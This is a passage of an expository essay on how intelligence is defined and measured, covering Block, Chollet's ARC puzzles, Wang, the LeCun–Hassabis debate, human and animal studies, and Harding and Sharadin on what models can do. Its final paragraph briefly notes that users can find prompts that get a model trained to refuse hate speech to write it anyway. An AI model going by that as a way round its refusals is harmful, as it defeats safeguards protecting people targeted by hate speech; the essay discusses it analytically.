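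Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. The definition he attacks is a claim about the concept of intelligence, so an imaginary counterexample can refute it. He adds that a smaller machine might do as well as real people, who misread questions, get bored and ramble.

His reply succeeds against someone who thinks "intelligent" simply means "able to reply sensibly". It is weaker against an explication in Carnap's sense, since a concept can be useful in science even if it gives odd results in imaginary cases. Block considers this defence and answers that nobody had given any reason to expect the definition to be fruitful in psychology. But people also use such definitions to predict how machines will affect the world, as Chalmers did, and a machine that nobody can build doesn't matter for that purpose.

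Daniel Dennett suggested adding a limit on resources to the definition, so that a system is intelligent if it replies sensibly without an exponential explosion of search, in which every extra step of a task multiplies the computing needed. Block asks whether the system must avoid the explosion altogether or only postpone it for long enough. If postponing it is enough, a trimmed-down version of his table might qualify. If not, people might fail to qualify, because our brains may also use methods that would break down on longer tasks. Block also says that Dennett concedes Block's main point by adding the limit, since it puts a condition on the processing inside the system.

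A limit on size and energy doesn't concede this, because we can weigh a machine and read its electricity meter without knowing how it works. If it fits in a suitcase and can talk sensibly about anything for an hour, it isn't searching a list of 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations. Majumdar's specification for AGI includes limits of this kind. Legg and Hutter rejected them as "either superfluous, or wrong", arguing that we don't normally judge intelligence relative to the resources something uses. They therefore have to give the table as much credit for an hour's conversation as they would give a person who replied equally well.

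A budget does not exclude all of Block's examples. He also imagines a computer that works out what you would say by calculating how each of your neurons will change. He thinks this machine is arguably unintelligent too, but admits he hasn't completed the argument. This example is much less convincing, because the computer has to work out each reply when someone asks the question, while the table contains every reply before the conversation begins.

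### Skill in relation to knowledge and training

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) argues that developers can raise a system's skill at a task without making it more intelligent, either by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying more training data. His example is a program that finds the recorded situation most similar to the current one and repeats the action stored with it. With enough records, it could play any video game well, but it would be no better at anything that didn't resemble them. The program is roughly Block's table, except that it also accepts near matches.

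Chollet thinks something similar happened with OpenAI Five, a program that learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play. It beat top human players at a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Within days of its public release, players who weren't champions found strategies that reliably beat it.

He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. On this view, skill is good evidence of intelligence in people, because nobody is born knowing how to play chess. Someone who plays well must have learned, and she could use the same ability to learn many other things. We can't draw this conclusion about a chess program, because its skill may come from what its programmers learned. So critics who stop being impressed by chess once a machine masters it are not necessarily being unfair to machines.

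Chollet's measure has four components:

- The scope is the set of tasks on which we compare systems, with a value for each task and a level of skill that counts as solving it.
- Priors are the relevant knowledge that a system has before training.
- Experience is the relevant information that a system receives during training and has not yet absorbed.
- Generalization difficulty is how much of the solution remains to be found, given what the system contained at the start and the simplest program that would have done perfectly in training.

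Leaving out some details, a system's score on one task is

value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and its intelligence is the average over the scope. Chollet expresses the last three quantities as fractions of the length of the solution, which is the shortest program that reaches the required skill.

We need to take priors into account because quick learning sometimes comes only from a head start. A Spanish speaker will usually learn Italian faster than a Korean speaker, but this doesn't show that the Spanish speaker is more intelligent.

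Suppose two parcel-sorting robots both learn to put 95% of parcels in the right bin, but one needs 500 labelled parcels and the other needs 500,000. They tie if we only count correctly sorted parcels. Suppose the shortest program for the task is 1,000 bits long. Each robot starts with 200 of these bits, so its priors are 0.2, and the generalization difficulty is 0.4 for both. The quick robot receives 400 bits of relevant information that it hasn't yet absorbed, so its experience is 0.4. The slow one receives 1,000 bits, because it often has to see the same thing again before it learns it, so its experience is 1.0. Leaving out value and skill, which are the same for both, the quick robot scores 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.67, and the slow one scores 0.4 ÷ (0.2 + 1.0), or about 0.33.

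The quick robot is twice as intelligent on this task, not a thousand times, because a parcel counts as experience only if the robot can still learn from it. Chollet would give almost no credit to a third robot that left the factory already able to sort 95% of the parcels, since it would have nothing left to learn. Block's table would score close to zero for the same reason.

As with universal intelligence, nobody can calculate these scores exactly, and they depend on the choice of reference machine. Chollet offers the formula as a guide for research and says other definitions may be valid too.

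Legg and Hutter's formula also favours quick learners, because a slow one loses reward while it is still learning. But they give an agent full credit for what it knows at the start, while Chollet counts that knowledge against it.

It is unclear whether knowledge should count against intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, describes efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but questions whether that is all the word means. A retired judge may learn new skills slowly but immediately see the flaw in an argument that confuses a bright student. The psychologist Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, roughly the ability to deal with new problems, from crystallized intelligence, which draws on what someone has learned. Chollet uses "intelligence" only for something close to the fluid kind. That kind might matter most to a firm choosing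 someone to train in a new field of law, but a client with a difficult case would probably prefer the judge.

### The grid puzzles

Chollet made a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), to put his definition into practice. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "complete the symmetrical pattern", and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles resemble the ones the bored child abandoned, but the test-taker has to draw the whole answer and get every square right.

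The puzzles require no language or schooling. Solving them requires only basic ideas about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and geometry, which Chollet, following a theory in developmental psychology, believes people are born with. Each of the 1,000 puzzles is different, and he kept 200 of them private so that neither AI systems nor their developers could prepare for them.

On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same style, the best score by an AI system rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. In 2019, Chollet thought the evidence showed that deep learning, the method behind most current AI, produced systems much like the program that looks up similar situations, although he allowed that later methods derived from it might do better. The rise in scores counts against this view. If the test puzzles were really new to the systems that now solve most of them, the comparison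 no longer fits, because a system that can only look things up could not work out an unfamiliar rule from three examples.

However, the scores don't measure how efficiently the systems learn. The test limits the number of examples in each puzzle but doesn't measure what a system learned beforehand, which counts as priors in Chollet's formula. A company could train a model on a million grid puzzles of its own. The model would probably solve more of the test, but its priors would also be greater, so it might be no more intelligent by his definition.

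Chollet anticipated this problem. He tried to choose puzzles that would be hard to generate artificially, and he advised against using such a test on systems with more prior knowledge than it assumes. The test assumes only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and that three is more than two. A language model trained on much of the internet has far more, so by Chollet's rule its score can't be fairly compared with a person's.

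A high score therefore neither refutes nor confirms the definition. To find out whether the systems had become better learners or had only been better prepared, we could train an older and a newer system on the same material and then test both on a kind of puzzle that neither had seen. The same question arises for ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the series.

The change is easier to describe on the task-based definition, because AI systems became much better at these puzzles. But how they improved still matters for predicting whether they will be good at other work. We should expect them to do better on unfamiliar tasks if they learned general ways of finding rules than if they practised on a million similar grids.

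### Adapting with too little

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Pei Wang also makes learning central, but he doesn't require the learner to reach any particular level of skill. He defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". A system's knowledge is insufficient if it has no procedure that solves its problem perfectly, and its resources are insufficient if it can't carry out such a procedure with the resources it has.

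Wang says that a system in this position is finite, works in real time and is open to new tasks. For example, a nurse in a busy emergency room can keep only so much in mind, new patients arrive while she is still treating others, and any of them may have something she has never seen before.

Adaptation means using past experience to prepare for the future, and using limited resources to meet unlimited demands. Wang counts an attempt as adaptation whether or not it succeeds. If the nurse has seen twenty cases of flu this week and treats the next feverish patient for flu, she is adapting even if the patient turns out to have malaria. The changes must happen within the system's lifetime and depend on its experience, so he excludes the evolution of a species.

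For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability". A program that sorts a list by the same correct procedure every time has no intelligence, however useful it is. Wang thinks a fixed ability such as instinct is simpler and more efficient than intelligence when nothing changes, and that neither works when everything changes unpredictably. Intelligence is most useful when the world changes slowly enough for past experience to remain useful.

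This definition excludes Block's table, which never has to adapt because it already has an answer to everything. It also excludes AIXI, the agent with the highest universal intelligence, because AIXI has unlimited computing power. Wang points out that people don't usually call it intelligent to solve a problem by examining every possibility and picking the best.

### Bees and composers

Crosby and Shevlin accept much of this in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, but they think Wang leaves out two kinds of intelligent system. A Resilient Expert has so much knowledge, and so many ways to solve each problem, that it never runs short. Their example is a bee, which navigates by landmarks, the position of the sun, the polarization of light on cloudy days and a record of its own speed and direction, so it rarely lacks the information it needs. A Fragile Genius does something extremely impressive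 but copes badly when knowledge or resources run out, like a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but can't reliably feed himself.

The composer isn't a strong counterexample. He has no procedure that is sure to produce a good symphony and no time to try every combination of notes, so he works with insufficient knowledge and resources whenever he composes. Crosby and Shevlin say that most of us are Fragile Geniuses too, since we would struggle to find food or treat injuries without our culture and technology. But depending on our context doesn't mean that we fail to adapt within it.

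The Resilient Expert is a harder case for Wang's definition. The bee is a doubtful example, because it has to learn the landmarks around its hive. But Crosby and Shevlin think an expert could have plentiful knowledge and resources in every domain and still be intelligent. If so, an agent can be intelligent without needing to adapt.

Their argument has the awkward consequence that Block's table is also a Resilient Expert, at least in conversation. Crosby and Shevlin say that an expert's resilience is hard-won and requires large investments. The table also required large investments, though its programmers made them. Most of the bee's abilities similarly came from evolution, so the size of the investment can't explain why the bee seems intelligent and the table doesn't. A better explanation is that the bee combines several kinds of evidence and can rely on one when another fails, whereas the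 table only looks things up. This supports Block's view that inner processing matters, but it gives us no reason to think that the processing must involve learning.

Crosby and Shevlin recommend giving the ability to solve complex tasks a larger role in Wang's definition. Chen makes a similar compromise after comparing six definitions, including learning efficiency and adaptation. Chen prefers to define intelligence by the ability to predict, but finds that this doesn't explain how a system benefits from its predictions, so adds the ability to benefit from them. Someone who always knows when it will rain but never takes an umbrella would lack this second ability.

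### Context and the missing threshold

Moving the original parcel-sorting robot to the dim warehouse lowered its score without changing anything inside it. A definition based on how an agent learns or processes information might therefore seem to avoid the objection about context.

Chollet's definition doesn't avoid the problem of context, and he doesn't think it should. He calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective" and rejects the idea of a single scale for all intelligence. He thinks people are specialized learners too. For example, they are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points on a map, but worse than one of the simplest possible rules at finding the longest. Under his definition, a robot that learned quickly in bright light and slowly in dim light would get a different score depending on how many dim warehouses the scope included.

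The score also depends on how the evaluator accounts for priors. Chollet considers it impractical to measure them fully, so he recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, which still requires someone to decide which priors to count. A better sequence of lessons can also raise a system's score.

His approach does reduce one kind of dependence on context. Suppose two robots get 40% of parcels right on their first morning in the dim warehouse. By lunchtime one gets 95% right, while the other still gets 40%. A measure of learning would detect this difference, which a test on the first morning would miss.

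Wang's definition comes closer to escaping the objection, because it lets us judge whether a system is intelligent without choosing a set of tasks. He counts the attempt to adapt, so an agent doesn't stop being intelligent when its surroundings change in a way that makes it fail. But he also thinks that intelligence comes in degrees, and that one system can be more intelligent than another by adapting more efficiently. If one robot adapts faster to new lighting and another to new kinds of parcel, we can't say which is more intelligent until we decide how much each change counts.

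The rival definitions also differ on where intelligence begins. Chollet considers general intelligence a spectrum. He needs a pass mark for each task but doesn't set one for intelligence itself. A system that learns nothing scores zero or close to it, but a score above zero can't be the threshold for intelligence, because even the program that looks up similar situations can generalize a little. Block thinks there is a threshold, since his table falls below it, but he says only that intelligence requires a certain "richness" of processing and admits he can't say much about what that is.

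Wang distinguishes most clearly between systems that adapt and systems with fixed abilities, but his definition excludes some very capable systems. By his definition, a chess program that never changes has no intelligence, even if it beats every human player, whereas Legg and Hutter would assign it a small amount. A thermostat that learns when a family comes home does adapt, but it doesn't qualify either, because it isn't open in his sense: nobody can give it a new kind of task.

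This line is harder to apply to language models. Wang wrote that deep learning had trouble with information that arrives piece by piece in real time. The numbers that make up a language model usually stay the same while people use it, so by itself the model looks like a fixed system. But during a conversation it can follow a rule the user has just invented, and its harness can save notes for the next conversation. If we count the conversation and the notes as part of the system, it adapts to things nobody planned for. Whether it is intelligent by Wang's definition then depends on where we draw the boundary between the system and its context.

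## Whether human intelligence is general

People are the usual example of an agent that can cope with things nobody planned for. If they can, at least one kind of agent keeps most of its intelligence when its surroundings change, and the objection about context is much weaker. Some AI researchers disagree and think that people are specialists who don't notice how narrow their speciality is.

### An octopus's body and the Moon

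Chollet took this view in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, two years before he published his measure of intelligence. He objected that people who expect an explosion imagine a brain in a jar, which someone could make more intelligent without changing its situation. In a later interview, *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he again questioned the definition of intelligence that people who expect an explosion take for granted.

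Chollet's essay calls intelligence "situational". It describes human intelligence as specialized in being human, just as an octopus's is specialized in being an octopus. Chollet doubted that a newborn human brain in an octopus's body would learn to use its eight limbs, or survive for more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company never master language. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have heard a single language with fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read. Today, people with very high IQs don't solve open problems or gain power in proportion to their scores. Chollet concluded that our environment limits us more than our brains do.

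Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. He said he knew of no serious writer who thought that problem-solving was independent of the environment. He argued that what matters is how many environments one design can handle. The human brain evolved on Earth but still works on the Moon, and it can learn to drive cars and fly planes, which our ancestors never did. As for the octopus, he expected that people at a console could learn to control an octopus-like robot, even if the part of the brain that moves our own limbs could not adapt to eight of them.

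The Moon landing also supports Chollet's case, since the astronauts depended on spacesuits, engineers on the ground and centuries of physics. But we can keep most of that context and change the agent. In January 1961 NASA launched a chimpanzee called Ham in a Mercury capsule, and about three months later Alan Shepard flew in another. Ham had learned to press levers when lights came on, and he did it well in flight. The same space programme supported both passengers, but no training would have enabled Ham to join its engineers. Civilization explains why people reached the Moon in 1969 and not in the Stone Age, but not why chimpanzees can't make use of civilization.

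Yudkowsky had a similar answer about children who grow up alone. Human children have nearly always had other people around them, so evolution had no reason to produce a brain that develops normally without them. The part of the brain that handles vision likewise needs light in childhood, but the light doesn't contain the ability to see. He also thought that we can learn little about what is possible from differences between people, because we all have nearly the same brain. In his view, the achievements of the cleverest humans no more set a limit for machines than the failure of the cleverest chimpanzees to build rockets sets one for us.

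Yudkowsky's evidence about culture is weaker because it comes from Go, a very favourable case for learning without human culture. Human Go players learn from teachers and a large store of recorded games, whereas the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed them all after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky saw no strong reason why a machine could not overtake us in science too. But the rules of Go are complete, and a program that plays itself gets the result at the end of each game, while a medical researcher may wait years for the result of one trial.

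### More general without being best at everything

Chollet's essay also cited the no-free-lunch theorem, which counts all possible problems equally, as proof that general intelligence doesn't exist. Yudkowsky replied with an example of how one method can be more general than another in a world that contains patterns.

Suppose we want to predict a coin that may be biased. One method always gives heads a 73% chance. Another is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely. After M heads and N tails, it gives the next toss a probability of heads of

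(M + 1) ÷ (M + N + 2)

The rule gives 1/2 before any tosses and 5/6 after four heads and no tails. If the coin lands heads 7% of the time, we should expect about 14 heads in 200 tosses. The rule would then give 15/202, or about 7.4%, while the fixed method would still predict 73%.

If the coin's true chance of heads is 73%, the fixed method is only slightly better than Laplace's rule, because the rule gets close to that figure within a couple of hundred tosses. A person can do better than Laplace's rule on the sequence HTTHTTHTT, because the person sees that the next toss should be heads, while the rule settles on a one-third chance. Yudkowsky therefore ranks the person above Laplace's rule in generality, and the rule above the fixed method, though none of the three is best in every case.

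Chollet could point out that this ranking depends on which sequences we count, but we have a reason to count these because they are the kinds we encounter. Yudkowsky accepts that we can understand intelligence only in relation to some class of problems, and adds that the class people can handle is very broad.

### LeCun and Hassabis

The disagreement returned in December 2025, between two of the best-known people in AI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there was no such thing as general intelligence and that our belief in our own generality is "simply an illusion". According to Fast Company's *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided* (2025), he said that we are general only across the problems we can imagine, and that there are many we can't. He also pointed to chess, which he thinks people play badly because they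 lack the memory to search through enough moves. In an earlier talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he had called human intelligence "quite specialized" and given this as the reason Meta avoided the term AGI.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes Hassabis as saying that brains are "in fact extremely general". He thought LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialize to some extent, but said that the brain could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He was also more impressed that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess than troubled that they play it imperfectly.

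In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, develop his side of the argument. They give two reasons why people call human intelligence general. An average educated adult can do many kinds of thing, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly, and humanity as a whole can produce a specialist in almost anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They think both reasons are circular, because people define generality by what humans do and then conclude that humans have it. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest human chess player, loses to programs that are not particularly difficult to write, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards.

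They reply to Hassabis that even if the brain could compute anything in principle, a real brain has limited memory, time and attention, so it can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. A rough count supports them. Sixty yes-or-no questions have 2<sup>60</sup> possible sets of answers. A rule that assigns a yes or no to each set can therefore be written in 2 to the power of 2<sup>60</sup> ways. If 10<sup>15</sup> bits were enough to describe any brain completely, there could be at most 2 to the power of 10<sup>15</sup> different brains. Since 2<sup>60</sup> is more than 10<sup>18</sup>, there are far more rules than possible brains.

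This count is correct, but it applies equally to an octopus and to any computer anyone could build. Almost all the rules that no brain can hold are also long tables with no pattern, which nobody needs to learn. Hassabis's standard is too easy to meet. With unlimited time and memory, a home computer from the 1980s could carry out any computation, and few people would call it extremely general.

In everyday speech, "general" doesn't require either of these things. A general hospital treats far more conditions than an eye clinic, though it can't treat everything. In this sense, people are much more general than octopuses. Goldfeder and colleagues reject this use. Chollet says that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense", which they call a contradiction in terms. They also say that Legg and Hutter's definition is not feasible, because no finite system could do well in all computable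 environments. But Legg and Hutter proposed a scale, which can be useful even if no system gets near the top.

The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to aim at AI that can learn to outdo people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. They would judge it by how quickly it adapts to new tasks. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that in 2026 LeCun described real intelligence as solving new problems without prior training. Hassabis praised the same ability when he mentioned chess and the 747. The two sides still disagree about how wide a range of tasks people can adapt to. Psychologists have studied this in people who were good at something in one place and apparently bad at it in another.

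### Arithmetic at the market

In the early 1980s, researchers in Recife, Brazil, bought fruit and other goods from children who worked in street markets. One researcher asked a boy of about 12 for the price of ten coconuts at 35 cruzeiros each. He worked out that three would cost 105 and six would cost 210, then added the price of the other four. He got the correct answer, 350, without using the shortcut of putting a zero after the 35.

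Nunes, Carraher and Schliemann (1985), in *Mathematics in the streets and in schools*, tested five such children, aged 9 to 15. The researchers first asked 63 questions as customers at the stalls, then gave each child a formal test with pencil and paper, based on problems the child had already solved there. The test included bare sums and short word problems. The children got 98% right at the market, 74% on the word problems and 37% on the bare sums. One child correctly charged 140 cruzeiros for four coconuts. On paper he gave 35 × 4 as 200, because he added the carried 2 to the 3 before multiplying.

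Anyone who saw only the written answer would wrongly conclude that the child couldn't multiply 35 by 4. The children probably used different methods in the two settings. At the stall they could add up groups of coconuts, and on paper they tried to follow a school procedure they hadn't mastered. The strangeness of a test doesn't fully explain the difference, because the children did twice as well on word problems as on bare sums in the same formal test.

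We can't generalize from the percentages, because five children are very few and vendors who can't calculate may not stay in business for long. The order of the tests is less of a problem than it seems, because the formal test came second and used familiar problems, which should have made it easier.

*The Untapped Math Skills of Working Children in India* reports that many child vendors could also work out hypothetical sales of goods they didn't sell, so their skill was not just a memory for prices. In Geoffrey Saxe's *Candy Selling and Math Learning*, children who sold sweets and also went to school used some of their school mathematics in their trade. Greiffenhagen and Sharrock (2014), in *School mathematics and its everyday other*, credit studies of this kind with correcting outdated ideas about reasoning, but question how researchers have drawn theoretical conclusions from them.

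A fall in the average score from the market to paper shows that context affects performance, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of arithmetic are unrelated. Suppose three vendors score 98, 94 and 90 percent at the market and 48, 40 and 32 percent on paper. All of them do far worse on paper, yet they rank in the same order. In another group, the average might be the same in both places while the order reversed. To find out whether the same people tend to do well in both contexts, we have to test many people in both and calculate a correlation, which runs from −1 through 0 (no relationship) to 1.

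*The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* describes a study that did this for different parts of arithmetic. The 291 children, aged 5 to 9, did addition, estimated answers and used known sums to work out new ones. A child can be much better at almost any one part of arithmetic than at another. But children who calculated better also tended to do better at the other two tasks, even though the researchers had matched the difficulty of those tasks to each child's level of calculation.

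### Reasoning at the racetrack

*A Day at the Races* (Ceci and Liker, 1986) compared a practical skill with IQ in 30 men who had gone to harness races regularly for years. Ceci and Liker classed 14 of them as experts because they could predict very well, from the printed records of past races, which horses would have the shortest odds at the start. The experts and the other 16 men both had an average IQ of about 100. Each man then compared 50 unnamed horses, one at a time, with a standard horse and estimated the odds between them. Ceci and Liker used statistical models to work out how he had combined the information.

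The experts considered many facts and adjusted the importance of each according to the others. For example, a fast time might count for more if the horse had been stuck on the outside of the track. The complexity of a man's reasoning barely correlated with his IQ, and experts with low IQs reasoned in more complex ways than non-experts with high IQs.

This refutes the idea that people with low IQs can't do complex reasoning. It is much weaker evidence that IQ makes no difference. With only 30 people, a correlation of zero in the sample is compatible with a true correlation as high as about 0.36. The sample also probably missed people who had tried to learn handicapping, found it hopeless and stopped going. *Domain-General Models of Expertise* (Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald, 2019) finds that small samples and a restricted range of ability make much of the research on experts hard to interpret.

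Ceci later tested whether the skill would carry over to the stock market. In *A day at the stock market*, he, Rosenblum and de Bruyn report that such knowledge doesn't transfer to an unfamiliar situation until someone points out the similarities. Chollet could take this as a sign that the skill is specific to the racetrack. But a hint would not have been enough if the men had lacked the reasoning ability, so they had it but didn't see that it applied.

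### Sternberg's contextual theory

Robert Sternberg, who included a person's "sociocultural context" in his definition of intelligence, built a theory around cases like these. In the 1980s he proposed that intelligence has three sides: the mental processes that people use, their experience with a task, and how they fit their abilities to the world they live in. In his contextual theory, which covers the third side, he argued that people act intelligently by adapting to their environment, changing it or choosing another. An office worker with an unreasonable manager might learn to work around him or persuade him to change, or she might find a new job. Which of these is intelligent depends on what she wants and what jobs are available.

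In Sternberg's theory, the same behaviour can be intelligent in one culture and foolish in another, but the mental processes behind intelligent behaviour may be the same everywhere. A person hunting and a person filling in a tax return both have to recognize a problem, plan a solution and check whether it works. Sternberg therefore rejects a single list of intelligent behaviours but keeps the idea that people share a set of basic abilities.

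He later called skill in dealing with everyday problems practical intelligence. He and his colleagues measured it by asking, for instance, how a new manager should handle a difficult situation, and comparing the answers with those of successful managers. They were looking for tacit knowledge, which people need in a job but nobody teaches them directly. In a study of 85 children in rural Kenya, they tested knowledge of the herbal medicines that families used for common illnesses. Children who knew more about the herbs tended to do worse on vocabulary tests.

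A school psychologist who relied on the vocabulary test would have badly underestimated those children. But both tests measure what a child has learned, and a child who spends her time on one kind of knowledge has less time for the other. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether children who learn quickly at school would also learn quickly about herbs.

### Why scores on different tests go together

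In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Later researchers found the same pattern in mental tests of nearly every kind. People with large vocabularies are on average better at mentally rotating shapes, remembering lists of digits and continuing patterns. The correlations vary in size, but they are almost always positive.

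Spearman explained the pattern by a general factor, g, which contributes to performance on every test alongside abilities specific to each one. In the simplest version, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, which are their correlations with g. If vocabulary has a loading of 0.8 and shape rotation 0.7, they should correlate at 0.56. Researchers estimate the loadings by finding those that best fit the observed correlations. In *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, Warne and Burningham (2019) did this for 97 data sets from more than 50,000 people and found a single general factor in 94. The first factor accounted for about 46% of the variation in scores on average, similar to its share in Western countries.

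When we compare people, the weights on different tests matter much less than Barack and Jaegle's example of the Fragile Genius suggests, because scores on different tests correlate. Suppose every test correlates at 0.5 with every other. If one psychologist adds up people's scores on ten tests and another uses ten different tests, their totals will correlate at about 0.91, so they will rank people in much the same order. If the tests were uncorrelated, the two rankings would be unrelated. In *Just One g*, Johnson and colleagues (2004) gave three separately designed sets of tests to 436 adults and found that the general factors from the three sets correlated almost perfectly.

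We can't infer from g that the brain contains one general ability. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that many small, unrelated abilities could produce the same correlations between tests. If there are 100 of these abilities and each test draws on a random 50, any two tests share about 25, and their scores correlate at about 0.5. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* gives ordinary reasons why skills go together, such as better schooling and nutrition, less exposure to lead, genetic differences, and brain size, which has a modest correlation.

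The g factor also doesn't settle the argument between LeCun and Hassabis, because it describes differences *between* people, while LeCun and Hassabis disagree about what all people can or can't do. Every human could be unable to do the same million tasks, and scores on the tests we do use would still correlate. The correlations also come from testing people, and *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* warns that an AI system's excellent score on an IQ test wouldn't justify assuming that it had broad abilities.

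### Test scores and success at work

IQ tests measure more than a knack for IQ tests, because they also predict how well people perform in their jobs, though estimates of the correlation have fallen. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put it at 0.51. Paul Sackett and colleagues reanalysed the older research in 2022 and got 0.31, because they thought earlier researchers had corrected too much for the fact that employers hired only some of the applicants. In 2024 Sackett and other colleagues looked only at studies from this century and got 0.22. Other psychologists still defend larger corrections.

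If we chose two workers at random and guessed that the one with the higher test score did the job better, we would be right about 67% of the time with a correlation of 0.51, 60% with 0.31, and 57% with 0.22, compared with 50% for a coin toss. These rates are low partly because a supervisor's rating is a rough measure of how well someone works. Still, most of what makes one worker better than another in a given job is something other than g, which could include experience and context. The study of 30 racegoers could easily have missed a correlation of 0.22 or 0.31.

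Linda Gottfredson, a sociologist who defends the importance of g, criticized Sternberg in *Dissecting practical intelligence theory* (2003). He and his colleagues had claimed that practical intelligence is separate from g and predicts everyday success at least as well. Gottfredson argued that they relied on a few small studies, often of people who had already been selected, such as managers and students at selective universities, and that they ignored most of the evidence that g predicts success in many areas of life. Such selection hides correlations. Height would hardly predict scoring among professional basketball players, since nearly all of them are tall, but it would predict scoring well if players were chosen at random from the public. Sternberg replied that his theory includes the abilities that IQ tests measure, and that tests of tacit knowledge improved predictions based on IQ.

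The lower estimates weaken Gottfredson's position somewhat, since she wrote when 0.51 was the standard figure. But they don't support the claim that practical intelligence predicts success as well as g does. To show that, Sternberg would have needed to test tacit knowledge in large, varied groups across many jobs. Without that evidence, his theory is better supported as an account of what g leaves out than as a rival to g.

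### Macphail's hypothesis about animals

The Recife children did badly on the written test because of how the researchers presented the problems. Euan Macphail, a British psychologist, suspected that researchers comparing animal species constantly mistake effects like this for differences in intelligence. In *Brain and Intelligence in Vertebrates* (1982), he proposed that all vertebrates other than humans have equal intellect, so a goldfish would be as intelligent as a monkey. He thought humans were an exception because we have language.

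A fish may fail a task that a rat can do because it can't see the signals clearly, doesn't want the food enough or can't make the required movement. Macphail called these contextual variables and held that researchers should rule them out before crediting the rat with more intellect. In one common test, the animal learns that the left-hand signal brings food, then that the right-hand one does, then the left again. Rats learn each reversal faster than the last. Goldfish did not improve in this way in Jeff Bitterman's early experiments, but they did when he and his colleagues later changed the training conditions.

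Critics objected that nobody could ever refute the hypothesis, because there is always another contextual variable to blame. Macphail could answer that he was only asking for the evidence that a claim of difference requires. That is reasonable, but failing to prove that two species differ does not prove that they are equal. He also has to treat eyesight and motivation as separate from intellect, which someone who agrees with Barack and Jaegle would not accept.

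Even when two species can learn the same thing, one may need more examples. Katz and Wright (2006), in *Same/Different Abstract-Concept Learning by Pigeons*, trained pigeons to respond one way to two matching pictures and another way to two different ones. Pigeons trained with only eight pictures couldn't do the task with new pictures, so they seemed to have no general idea of sameness. The pigeons improved as the researchers added pictures, and after training with 256 they did as well with new pictures as with familiar ones. Monkeys had needed 128 to do this. A researcher who had stopped at eight would have mistaken an effect of the training for a limit on what pigeons can learn, as Macphail warned. The monkeys still rank higher on Chollet's measure, though, because they needed fewer examples to acquire the same skill.

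Correlations across tasks can also help distinguish intelligence from context, because different tasks make different demands on an animal's eyes, limbs and appetite. If context alone explained the differences between two species' results, we would expect each species to do better on the tasks that suited it. *Do Some Taxa Have Better Domain-General Cognition than Others?* (Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson, 2006) combined many laboratory studies of primates and found that some groups, especially the great apes, tended to do better across different types of task. It found no sign that any group was good at only one type. A defender of Macphail could reply that apes may be more at ease with human experimenters, which would help them in every task.

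## How an AI system's measured ability depends on the conditions of the test

Like Macphail's fish, an AI model can fail a test for reasons other than a lack of ability. The instructions may be unclear, a necessary tool may be missing, or the software that runs the model may delete the model's earlier work. Anyone measuring the model's ability has to decide which of these failures count against it.

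### What it means for a model to try

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin have proposed that, roughly, a model can do something if there are some conditions in which it would reliably succeed if it tried. The conditions include the wording of the prompt, the available tools and the way a program picks each word from the model's predictions. The model must succeed across many examples, since even a program that typed random characters would occasionally get a sum right.

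In this sense, a model tries to do a task if aiming at that task best explains its output. This is close to Dennett's view of goals, and it doesn't require desire or effort. Harding and Sharadin suggest testing whether a model is trying by changing the input. Suppose a model answers 57 when someone asks for 23 + 34. If it was adding, its answer should change when we replace 23 with 24, and stay the same when we write "plus" instead of the sign. But if the user had told it to reply 57 to everything, it would answer 57 whatever the numbers were, so it would have given the right answer without trying to add.

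On this definition, the bored child's random ticks are no evidence of whether she can do the puzzles, because she wasn't trying to. Similarly, a model trained to refuse requests for hate speech rarely tries to write any, but users can find prompts that get around the training, and the model then writes it as well as before. Harding and Sharadin conclude that the training mostly changes what the model tries to do, not what it can do. They admit that perfect training would be a problem for their account. If no prompt could make the model try, we would want to say it had lost the ability, but it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried.

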